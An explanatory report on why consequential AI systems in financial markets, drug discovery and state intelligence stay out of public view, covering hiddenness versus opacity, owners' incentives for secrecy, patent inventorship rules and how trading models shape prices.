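# Consequential AI systems that stay out of public view: markets, drug discovery and state intelligence

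## What does it mean for a consequential AI system to stay out of public view?

An AI system is consequential when its outputs change outcomes for many people or move large sums of money, whether or not those people know it exists. Financial markets, drug discovery and state intelligence all contain such systems. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell and so sets the prices at which others trade, can let a model continually adjust those prices. A drug company can use a model to rank drug targets, the molecules in the body that its future drugs would act on. An intelligence agency can use one to sort people and places by how much attention they deserve. Such intelligence work is often classified, which means the government restricts knowledge of it to people with clearance and punishes disclosure.

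How consequential an AI system is depends on how many decisions follow from its output and how much is at stake in each. This has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) counts spam filters, fraud detection, loan qualification and credit scoring among the "socially consequential" mechanisms of classification and ranking, and some of those run on fairly simple statistics.

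A system is out of public view when it is largely absent from public debate. Somebody may be keeping it secret, or nobody outside may have noticed it. A firm's rivals or a foreign spy service may still know a good deal about a system that voters have never heard of. The forum post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), mentions a similar case, the Manhattan Project, which was the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders kept it secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

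### How the models come about and where they run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. During training, the model works through examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

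The systems that price shares or screen molecules can be much narrower and cheaper than that. But the line between narrow and general-purpose systems is blurry. The Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to various tasks.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, but researchers disagree about whether the term covers systems that are also used outside it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) include any model that does privileged work inside an AI company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They do so because counting only models used exclusively inside the company would leave out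 many that do safety-critical work. Their definition makes sense for studying risks inside AI companies, but the exclusive one is better for asking what the public can see, since anyone can at least try out a model that is on sale.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also distinguishes between models that a company uses internally before releasing them and models that it only ever uses internally. A market maker's pricing model would normally never be released, although few people in finance would call that internal deployment.

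### Five ways of being out of view

An outsider can lack different pieces of knowledge about a system, and it helps to keep them apart.

- The existence is secret. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and revision before it released GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts, and in that time the public had no announced model to discuss.
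- The ability is secret. Suppose an AI company sells a weaker version of its model and keeps the full one for its own staff.
- The use is secret. Suppose an intelligence agency runs an ordinary commercial language model over intercepted messages and tells nobody.
- The use is known, but nobody can attribute an effect to it. Traders know that models place orders on an exchange, yet no outsider can say how much of a morning's price move came from any one of them.
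- Everything is on record and nobody looks. Every Cure, an American non-profit, openly uses AI to match existing medicines with diseases they might treat, and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, still had to introduce it to readers as an unfamiliar use of AI.

Only secret existence, secret ability and secret use require somebody to conceal something. When nobody can attribute an effect, the system's owner may be as puzzled as anyone else, and nobody has to hide a public record for it to be neglected. The Conversation's article calls the AI that helps to coordinate millions of flights and train trips largely "hidden", but the word fits loosely, because railways and airlines have no particular reason to hide it and passengers just don't ask how timetables are made.

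A system can be out of view in several of these ways at once, and which ones apply can change. GPT-4 went from unannounced to world-famous in a day. An organization's statement that it uses AI may reveal very little. When a trading firm admits to using machine learning, outsiders still do not know how good its model is or how it affects prices.

### Hidden is different from opaque

The term "black box", which people often use for secret systems, mixes up two problems: hiding, which limits what outsiders know about a system, and opacity, which limits what anyone, including the owner, can understand about it. A bank that scores borrowers with a secret ten-line formula has a hidden system that is easy to explain. A developer that publishes every weight of a large language model has hidden little about the model itself, but neither the developer nor its critics can fully explain why it gave a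 particular answer.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher similarly distinguished two worries about government by algorithm. The "hiddenness concern" is that these systems collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent, which violates their privacy and control over personal information. The "opacity concern" is that the systems work in ways inaccessible to human reason, which undermines people's ability to take part in the public decisions that bind them. Danaher considered opacity at least as serious and less discussed.

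His tax example shows why. Software might pick out people for an audit only when an official asks it to, or it might search the records continuously and issue recommendations that officials carry out. A human is involved either way, but if the pattern behind a recommendation is too complex to put into words, the official can't easily question it, and full disclosure of the system would not help much.

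Danaher's argument covers coercive public decisions, so it applies far better to an intelligence agency than to a market maker or a drug company, whose decisions need no democratic mandate. His concept of hiddenness is also too narrow for this report because it concerns the use of personal data, and a model that screens molecules may use none and still be entirely hidden.

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* uses "opacity" more broadly, for deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical skill, and the difficulty that comes from machine learning itself. Only the third is opacity in the sense used above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates poorly understood inner workings, which it lists as a technical problem, from developers' incentives to keep information proprietary, which it lists as an institutional one. A disclosure law can address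 the institutional problem, but it cannot make a model intelligible.

If an AI system's owner cannot explain its outputs, outsiders will find it harder to trace an effect back to the system, even when they know it is running.

### Why the debate gathers on chatbots

Newspapers wrote much more about AI after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 news articles from the twelve months around the launch and found that media attention rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) followed three leading American dailies from 2010 to 2024. Their coverage of AI was minimal until 2015, rose to a peak in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023.

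Legislators also focused on chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 American states, plus three federal proposals. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) reports that 11 states had passed such laws by June 2026.

Chatbots get this attention mostly because people use them directly. A user can save a conversation and show it to a reporter or a judge. The Future of Privacy Forum ties the bills to worries about young people and to several incidents involving self-harm, and it counts 13 lawsuits, most of them brought by parents. A pricing model has no public users, and the person on the other side of the trade sees only a price. A patient never sees the ranking that led a company to drop one drug candidate and fund another, and so has no transcript to object to.

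An AI system can stay out of public view even when people use it, because they may not recognise it as AI. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a Gallup survey from January 2025 in which nearly all Americans used products with AI features and 64% did not realise it. Vicsek and colleagues point out that news media also depend on leads and information from public and private organisations. A firm that trades on its own account has no customers to attract, so it has less reason than a chatbot company to give reporters information.

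Legislators can evidently take an interest in AI systems that voters never talk to. In 2025 the largest group of state AI bills, 20% of them, dealt with how government agencies buy, run and oversee AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*. New York alone introduced 30, though few became law. Outside their own agencies, however, states regulated AI where its harms were easy to see. By 2026 chatbots had become the top category of state AI legislation, according to Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm*.

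Both newspaper studies measure coverage of AI in general, so they don't show that chatbots displaced coverage of other AI systems. The number of articles about trading models may have held steady, or even increased, while the total rose sharply.

### From Hibbard's essay to internal models

Concern about AI operating out of public view predates ChatGPT. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) argued that AI had already arrived but people had trouble recognising it. Google, Facebook, Amazon and the phone companies were using it in their data networks to set prices, target advertising and political campaigns, and detect fraud and terrorists. Hibbard reasoned that because a person can know about 200 people well, no one can notice patterns in the dealings of millions. He expected competition among organisations to drive progress and give each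 of them a motive to keep its work secret.

Hibbard expected people to say AI had arrived once computers could talk, but warned that talking machines would be a small part of AI and that most of it would stay "invisible to us". In the same essay, Hibbard accepted that competing organisations have valid reasons for secrets and asked for a balance with the public interest. In a follow-up the next year, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) went further and hoped for overwhelming public opinion against "secret, large-scale AI projects".

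Hibbard's forecast about talking computers has proved very accurate. The part about secrecy is harder to assess because he reasoned from incentives and named no secret system. The essay also conflates things that somebody hides with patterns that are too big for a human mind to see.

In the early 2020s, a participant in an online forum asked in which areas AI systems already have their largest effects. The participant reasoned that useful systems take time to build and deploy, so more powerful versions will probably matter first in the areas where AI matters today. Their best guesses were the selection of content on social media, because of its scale, and surveillance in China, because of its obvious harm. They also considered algorithmic trading and medical diagnosis, among others, and listed autonomous weapons and cyber tools as uncertain cases. The discussion produced guesses but no measurements.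 One respondent who worked in the field said that non-disclosure agreements covered much of what they knew.

Since 2025 the concern has centred on models that AI companies use internally. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the habit of treating public release as the moment when safety checks matter. A few months later *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that develop them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) complained that policymakers were debating chatbots and deepfakes while the most advanced AI was being developed in private. These papers are about general models that do research for their makers, whereas Hibbard wrote about a network that watches the public. The motive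 they describe, keeping an advantage over competitors, is the one Hibbard described in 2015.

### Documented, inferred or conjectured

Outsiders usually lack the best evidence about hidden systems, so it matters how well supported each claim is. A claim is documented when someone in a position to know has put it on record: the owner, a court, a regulator, or a reporter with papers or witnesses. It is inferred when no record states it but documented facts make it likely, in which case readers must be able to check the reasoning. It is conjectured when it merely fits what people know.

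In 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers reported that August that the model's release was still months away. The models behind the leading chatbots also spend months inside their companies before release, which suggests that the best model in a laboratory is often ahead of the best one on sale. The idea that some company has a system many years ahead of everything public is conjecture.

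An outsider who finds no trace of a secret AI system cannot tell from that alone whether the system is well hidden or does not exist, so a lack of evidence never proves concealment. But if the search was good and a real system would probably have left traces, finding nothing is a reason to think that the system does not exist.

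## Why would an owner hide a powerful system, and what pushes the other way?

Secrecy costs money because an owner has to restrict access, bind staff with contracts and give up any income that publicity would have brought in. So an owner who deliberately hides a system presumably expects the secret to be worth more than it costs. The secret protects very different things in trading, drug research and intelligence.

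### Alpha decay

Alpha is a fund's return beyond what its exposure to known risks would explain. A trading advantage shrinks as others learn of it or copy it, which is called alpha decay. Suppose a model finds that certain shares tend to be too cheap on Mondays, and its owner buys them on Monday and sells later in the week. Once other firms know this, they buy on Monday too, which pushes the price up and shrinks the discount for everybody.

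McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much a method's returns fall when it becomes public. They took 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had linked to future stock returns. For each one, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest expected returns and bets against the fifth with the lowest. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month over the years the original study covered. Compared with that period, it earned 26% less between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication.

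The gap before publication shows how much of the fall in returns could be due to luck. A pattern that a researcher found by luck will fade in new data whether or not anyone has heard of it, so luck explains at most the 26% fall before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points to be explained by investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it, or about 43% of what the portfolios earned just before publication. Trading volume in the affected shares also rose after publication, which fits this explanation.

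Part of the returns remained, especially among shares that are costly to trade. But returns fell most for the predictors that had originally earned the most, so the owner of a very good method has the most to lose from publicity.

None of these predictors came from a secret AI system, and a journal article reveals far more than a firm's mention that it uses machine learning. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a strategy built on TimesFM, a published forecasting model, against historical prices. The strategy's returns fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no abrupt drop when either version of TimesFM came out. This is only one simulated strategy, but the result makes sense because publishing a general tool doesn't reveal which trades to make.

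Keeping quiet does not stop the decay either, because rivals with similar data and similar models can find the same pattern by themselves. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that the returns of a strategy based on language models declined as more investors adopted such models. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put this into a formula for the half-life of a trading signal, the time in which its returns halve:

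h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI users chasing the same signals. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the half-life is about 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and their predictions are fairly similar, the model gives about 18 months. Meng and Chen got these figures from a calibrated simulation, not from measurements of real trading, so the 18 months should not be taken too literally. It is plausible, though, that signals fade faster when more institutions use AI, which would mean that secrecy protects a signal's value for less time in a crowded market.

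### Patents and trade secrets

A drug company, unlike a trader, can publish an invention and still stop others from using it. A patent lets the owner exclude imitators, normally until 20 years after filing, in return for a description that would let a skilled person make the invention. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. This protection has no fixed term, but it does not apply against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

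*IP Issues Surrounding Machine Learning and AI in the Pharmaceutical Space* (Fox, Morozova and Muttock, 2023) points out that computing firms have typically favoured trade secrets, while drug companies have favoured patents. A company that finds drugs with AI can easily use both. It patents the molecule, because chemists can analyse any pill on sale, and keeps the model secret, because it never has to release it.

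Mondaq's *AI-Assisted Drug Discovery After USPTO Inventorship Guidance Updates* lists prompts, training data and model weights as things a company can hold as trade secrets. US law requires the owner to take "reasonable measures" to protect them. A researcher who pastes confidential data into a public chatbot could weaken the company's claim, so the law encourages drug companies to use closed systems.

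A patent on a compound also reveals very little about the AI used to find it. Applicants have to describe the compound and how to make it, but not how they found it, according to IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025). Even companies that work only on AI drug discovery usually leave their methods out.

Until a company files for a patent, secrecy is its only protection. Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, reported that Pheast Therapeutics, founded on work that a Stanford researcher published in 2019, began its first human trial in April 2025, but a Shanghai company, Antengene, had begun trials of a drug against the same target in 2023. The patent lawyer Dean Farmer told the site that he sometimes advises clients to file a cheap patent on a project they intend to kill, as a "head fake" to mislead competitors.

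Although these stories aren't about AI, AI probably strengthens the motive for secrecy. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors who can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related candidates. If rivals can read a patent and design around it in weeks instead of years, the owner loses more by publishing than before.

### Who invented the molecule?

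US patents require a human inventor, and this affects how openly a company can talk about its AI. Stephen Thaler, the founder of Imagination Engines, challenged the rule by naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor on two US applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, agreed that only humans can be inventors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

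Britain's Supreme Court also ruled unanimously against Thaler, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The European Patent Office reached a similar result, according to Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026).

Thaler had insisted that no human was the inventor, so the American ruling left open what happens when people use AI and name themselves as inventors, as Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) explains. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) now covers that case. It withdrew guidance from February 2024, which had used a test for joint inventors and required the human's contribution to be significant. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention.

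Conception means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A goal or a research plan does not count.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks a certain protein, and the model produces one that works. The chemist had a goal, but it is doubtful whether the chemist conceived the molecule. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S.* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that operating the tool makes someone an inventor. If no human conceived the invention, the patent may be invalid or unenforceable, according to Mondaq.

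A press release saying that the AI designed the drug by itself would therefore help any competitor trying to invalidate the patent. It is safer for the company to say that chemists designed the drug with help from software. Patent examiners will rarely challenge that account, because the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Applicants also have no general duty to mention AI unless it is material to whether they can get the patent, according to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026).

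Investors, on the other hand, may well want to hear that the AI did everything. The rule gives companies a motive to play down their AI in one setting while advertising it in another, though this doesn't show that any particular company has done so. A company can also comply honestly by having its chemists make real decisions and keep dated records of them.

### Sources and methods

Intelligence agencies protect their "sources and methods", meaning the people, devices and techniques that supply their information, because a target who knows a method can evade it. US law makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for this protection. If smugglers learn that a model flags phones that are switched off before a meeting, they will leave their phones on at home. An agency can lose all use of an exposed method because its targets can cut off the data, whereas a trader whose rivals copy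 a method still keeps a share of the profits.

Revealing an intelligence source can mean losing it, as Britain learned in 1927. Its codebreakers were reading Soviet diplomatic telegrams, and the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted from them in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union switched to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if the sender uses it correctly, and Britain lost access to high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for many years.

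In the Second World War, Britain was much more careful. Before attacking ships it had located through decoded messages, it often sent a reconnaissance plane so that the enemy would think the plane had found them.

An AI system deserves the same protection if disclosure could lead its targets to change their behaviour. This justifies hiding the particular signals a model looks for and the networks it draws on. The case for hiding that an agency uses AI to sort its material is much weaker, because any competent adversary will already assume it. Officials can go to prison for revealing too much and rarely suffer for withholding too much, so they have little reason to distinguish carefully between the two.

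### Regulators, courts and the public

Owners in all three fields can also hide a system to avoid regulation and lawsuits. A regulator is unlikely to write rules for a system it has never heard of, and people who can't show that a system affected them will struggle to sue.

Secrecy can shield a programme from legal challenge, as two American surveillance cases show, although neither was about AI. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law on foreign-intelligence surveillance because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a secret court order for the phone records of Verizon customers. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued over that separate programme, and in 2015 a federal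 appeals court held that the law the government relied on did not authorise it.

Backlash can also come from inside an organisation. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested after learning that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Even when such motives seem likely, they are hard to prove, because owners give more respectable reasons for secrecy that are often also true. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit will say it is protecting a trade secret, and an agency that wants to avoid embarrassment will say it is protecting its intelligence sources and methods.

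### Reasons to talk

Jane Street shows why a secretive firm might still want publicity. As a proprietary trading firm, it trades with its own money, so it owes no reports to outside investors. In April 2026 it publicised a deal with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CNA's *Jane Street signs $6 billion AI cloud deal with CoreWeave, boosts stake* reported that Jane Street committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave's cloud services and bought $1 billion of its shares. The share purchase made it CoreWeave's fifth-largest shareholder.

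Jane Street's most likely reason for its joint announcement with CoreWeave was recruiting. In the announcement, CoreWeave (2026) compared the trading firm to a frontier AI lab, and the text ends with a link to Jane Street's machine-learning jobs. According to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*, access to computing power has become critical to AI engineers choosing an employer. Jane Street advertises "tens of thousands" of high-end AI chips to applicants, and its competitor XTX Markets advertises 25,000. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* even ranks trading firms by their hardware. Neither company gave recruiting as the reason, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

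Jane Street hardly needed to impress lenders, since it made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Blockworks, *Trading toward AGI*). CoreWeave had more to gain from publicity about their deal, because it is listed on the stock market, had more than $14 billion of debt and was announcing its third major deal in a week. Jane Street also benefits as a CoreWeave shareholder if investors like the news. The publicity may therefore have come as much from CoreWeave as from Jane Street. In August another trading firm, Hudson River Trading, made a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave that also became public (Faridi, 2026, *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure*).

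Jane Street mainly revealed the size of its budget. Ron Minsky, its co-head of technology, also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the firm's models are meant to "predict a fair value for a thing" and that some of its fastest strategies have to respond within 100 nanoseconds. Rivals learn from this that Jane Street is serious about AI, but not which data matter or how accurate the predictions are.

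Young drug companies usually need outside money. Small companies tend to file their patents early, with less data, to attract investors, while large ones file as late as they can because the patent term starts at filing. But this pressure to disclose doesn't always make the data public. A company considering licensing a drug will examine experimental results, most of which may never appear in the patent, as IPKat points out. The drug's owner can therefore fully satisfy a customer without publishing those results.

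A state that wants to deter an enemy has to let the enemy know roughly what it can do, but it can show the result while keeping the method secret. Learning how much a trading firm spends on computing might similarly discourage its competitors, although it might just as well provoke them to spend more.

Researchers care about prestige, which secrecy can deny them. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. By then, American academics had long since reinvented it and become famous. Researchers who want recognition may not accept this kind of secrecy, so their employers either pay them more or let them publish something.

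### When hiding pays

Suppose a secret method earns its owner 100 a year and will stay useful for T years. If the owner reveals it, the method loses a share s of its earnings from then on, but the owner gains a one-off sum G, perhaps from better recruits or a new investor. Hiding the method brings in 100 × T, while revealing it brings in 100 × (1 − s) × T + G. The owner therefore makes more by hiding it whenever the lost earnings, 100 × s × T, are larger than G.

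| Case | Share lost (s) | Useful years (T) | Lost by revealing | One-off gain (G) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 40% | 5 | 200 | 150 | Hide |
| The full method, with a larger gain | 40% | 5 | 200 | 250 | Reveal |
| The full method, soon obsolete | 40% | 3 | 120 | 150 | Reveal |
| Only the size of the computing budget | 5% | 5 | 25 | 150 | Reveal |

The 40% is close to the 43% that follows from McLean and Pontiff's figures. The last row resembles Jane Street's position, assuming the announcement took away very little of its advantage.

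A real trading method would earn less over time. If it starts by earning 100 a year and its earnings halve every 58 months, it earns about 694 in total, and losing 40% of that costs the owner 278. With the 18-month half-life from Meng and Chen's model, it earns only 216 in total, and a 40% loss costs 86. An owner who could gain 150 by revealing the method should therefore hide it if the half-life is 58 months, but reveal it if the half-life is 18 months. The spread of AI in trading could make firms' secrets less worth keeping by making methods fade faster, even though people might expect it to make firms more secretive.

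In drug research, a patent lets a company disclose a molecule and lose little of its value, because imitators can read about it but cannot sell it. Intelligence methods have no such protection. When the British government revealed decrypted Soviet telegrams in 1927, it got the political benefit, while its codebreakers lost nearly all the value of their method. A secret can therefore get out even when keeping it would be better overall, because those who decide to reveal it may not bear the loss.

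The example leaves out one reason to keep a method secret and one reason to publish it. An owner can publish a secret method later but can't take back a publication, which is a reason to wait. But secrets can leak, and the owner then bears the harm of disclosure without getting the benefits of publishing.

### Concealment and silence

All of this assumes that the owner chose to hide the system, but often the owner was merely silent because nobody asked and nothing required an answer. Silence differs from concealment, in which someone acts to keep information from people who would otherwise have had it, as when a company files a decoy patent or an agency disguises where a tip came from.

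Drug patents often don't say whether AI was used. According to IPKat, the legal scholars Freilich and Rai couldn't find patents on AI-derived drugs just by searching for mentions of AI. They had to start with companies that marketed themselves as AI drug developers and look up their patents, 77 in all. They also couldn't tell how much the ordinary drug companies in their comparison group used AI. Those companies hadn't refused to disclose it, since the patent form has no place to report it.

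An owner who notices that nobody is asking, and is glad of it, falls between deliberate concealment and never having thought about disclosure. A drug company worried about inventorship might be in that position, but from outside its patent looks the same as one from a company that never considered the matter. To establish concealment, an outsider needs evidence of an act, such as a false statement, a refusal to answer a direct question or an instruction to staff.

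Confidentiality agreements are weak evidence that a company is hiding a powerful system. Trade-secret law protects only owners who take precautions, so a sensible company makes its staff sign such agreements whether or not its model is powerful.

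## How does AI move markets without outsiders seeing it?

XTX Markets, a proprietary trading firm in London, says on its website that it uses machine-learning models to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments, including shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies. The firm trades about $250 billion a day in 35 countries with only 300 employees. But outsiders cannot find out how this trading affects prices, such as whether, without XTX, the euro would have closed a little lower on a given day or a pension fund would have paid slightly less for its shares.

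In markets, the public often knows that a firm uses AI but can't see the effect, in large part because of how a forecast turns into a price.

### From data to a trade

A trading firm starts by collecting data, mostly past prices, past trades and the orders currently waiting on exchanges. In older kinds of machine learning, a person has to tell the model which features of the data matter, such as how far a share has moved in the past minute. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, lets the model find the features itself. XTX Markets' March 2026 slides, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making*, explain that such a model can use data on all kinds of assets at once. Oil prices might help predict an airline's share price, for example, even if nobody at the firm thought to look. According to the slides, larger models with more data generally forecast more accurately,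 although the improvement eventually tails off.

The model forecasts what an instrument will shortly be worth. If the forecast for a share is €50.02, a market maker might offer to buy at €50.01 and sell at €50.03. When it buys from one investor and sells to another, it earns the two-cent difference, called the spread. If the forecast then rises to €50.05, the firm raises its quotes to €50.04 and €50.06. Even though nobody has traded, a buyer now has to pay three cents more unless another firm offers a better price.

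The firm can also trade on the forecast directly. If somebody else still offers the share at €50.03, the firm buys it. Using up the cheap offers pushes the price towards the firm's forecast. XTX does both, trading on exchanges and other venues and quoting prices directly to clients.

The forecast also affects how much the firm is willing to trade. A market maker that trusts its model can offer to sell 10,000 shares at €50.03, while one that doesn't might offer 500 or quote a wider spread. These choices determine liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price.

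Competing models then use the new prices as data to adjust their own quotes. Several firms may move within a fraction of a second, so someone who studies the record afterwards cannot easily tell which one led, especially since orders on most large exchanges carry no public name.

### Weak signals and heavy noise

XTX earns very little on each trade. City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* reports, citing company filings, that the firm's revenue rose 44% in 2025 to just under £4 billion. If XTX trades $250 billion a day, about 250 days a year, it earns less than $100 for every $1 million it trades.

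The margin is thin partly because prices are hard to predict. The slides compare predicting them to "trying to hear a whisper in a hurricane", because random fluctuations obscure the small part of a price movement that follows a pattern. The patterns also change, so a model can learn one that is about to disappear. A powerful model can also easily mistake noise for a pattern. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless patterns and accepts any result that luck would produce one time in 20, about 50 of them will look useful.

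A firm that trades often enough can profit from a very weak signal. Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of the next price movement 51% of the time, with wins and losses of equal size. In 100 independent trades it should win 51, but luck typically shifts the number of wins by about five, so nobody could distinguish the model from a coin toss. In a million trades it should win 510,000, and luck typically shifts that by only about 500, so the firm can be practically certain that the model works.

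An investor on the other side of 100 of the firm's trades couldn't tell the results from ordinary luck, so a model can earn a great deal in a year without anyone noticing a loss. Investors may even be better off on balance, because a market maker with accurate forecasts can afford a narrower spread.

XTX spends heavily on finding these signals. Besides the 25,000 chips it advertises, it has more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage, and it plans to invest over €1 billion in a data centre complex in Finland.

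### Trading away from the exchange

Some of XTX's prices never appear on an exchange. In Britain and the EU it runs "systematic internalisers", which let it trade with clients directly from its own account. Teleborsa's *XTX Markets balza in testa al trading bilaterale in Europa* (2026) reports that XTX traded €177 billion of European shares with clients in 2025, 50% more than the year before. The broker Rosenblatt Securities ranked it first by this measure among independent non-bank firms. Direct trading by all firms made up 40% of European share volume that year. Electronic market makers increasingly tailor their quotes to each client.

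Everybody can see and react to a price that a firm quotes on an exchange, but if the firm quotes to just one client, other investors can learn the price only later, and only if a trade follows. Regulators collect much more information. XTX expects more trading to shift towards these private quotes. According to its slides, firms with a lot of computing power will prefer to deal with trusted partners because trading on the main exchanges can leak information.

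The Bank of Canada published the slides on its website, although every page is marked "Private & Confidential". They name no data source or trading rule, so they would be little help to a competitor's trading. Like staff confidentiality agreements, the label alone is poor evidence that a firm has something remarkable to hide.

### What the largest firms earn

XTX is small compared with its American competitors. The table shows their trading revenue, and for XTX its total revenue.

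| Firm | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion, January to July |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion, April to June alone |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | More than $15 billion, January to September |
| XTX Markets | Just under £4 billion | No figure yet |

The 2025 figures for the three American firms come from Hedgeweek, which cites a Reuters report. For 2026, Jane Street's revenue comes from IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, Hudson River's from Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, and Citadel Securities' from *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Nearly all these numbers come originally from unnamed people who know the firms' results, and only XTX's comes from published accounts.

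Trading firms' revenue figures don't measure what AI earns. Jane Street's $39.6 billion in revenue includes gains on its stakes in private companies, among them the AI developer Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell exactly how much came from trading. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich estimated that non-bank trading firms together took in $114 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). It attributed $30.2 billion of that to market making and $84.3 billion to trading and investing the firms' own money.

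A firm's revenue can be a misleading measure of how well its fast trading models are performing. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026 (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies, accounted for up to $7 billion of the loss, according to eFinancialCareers, and it also lost money on Asian shares. Yet Turner Batty, a partner at the firm, told staff that its short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

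Market share is a better guide to influence. *Evolving Our Equities Franchise*, a letter to clients by Esposito (2025), put Citadel Securities' share of daily US equity trading at nearly 25%, and 星島日報 reports that the firm handles more than a third of share trades by American retail investors. A firm of that size clearly affects the prices many people get. But even these figures don't separate trades decided by a learning model from trades that followed fixed rules.

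### Funds that say they use AI

Hedge funds are easier to study because they manage money for outside investors and describe their strategies to them. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) used such descriptions to estimate what AI adds to returns. They had a large language model sort more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2012 and 2024. The categories ranged from advisers whose AI directly drives investment decisions to those who only mention AI in a risk warning. The researchers also matched advisers to job advertisements to see who was hiring AI staff.

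One study classified 7,896 US hedge funds to compare their returns. A fund counted as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and generate trading signals.

Before 2017, the AI-driven funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other funds, or roughly 6 points a year, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of the study. In later years the advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their lead. AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 points a month, which makes it less likely that they did better only because they belonged to better firms.

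This looks like alpha decay, with AI's advantage disappearing as more funds used it. But the gap could also have closed because the other funds started using machine learning without mentioning it in their descriptions. The study would then be comparing AI users with other AI users, and AI might be as useful as ever.

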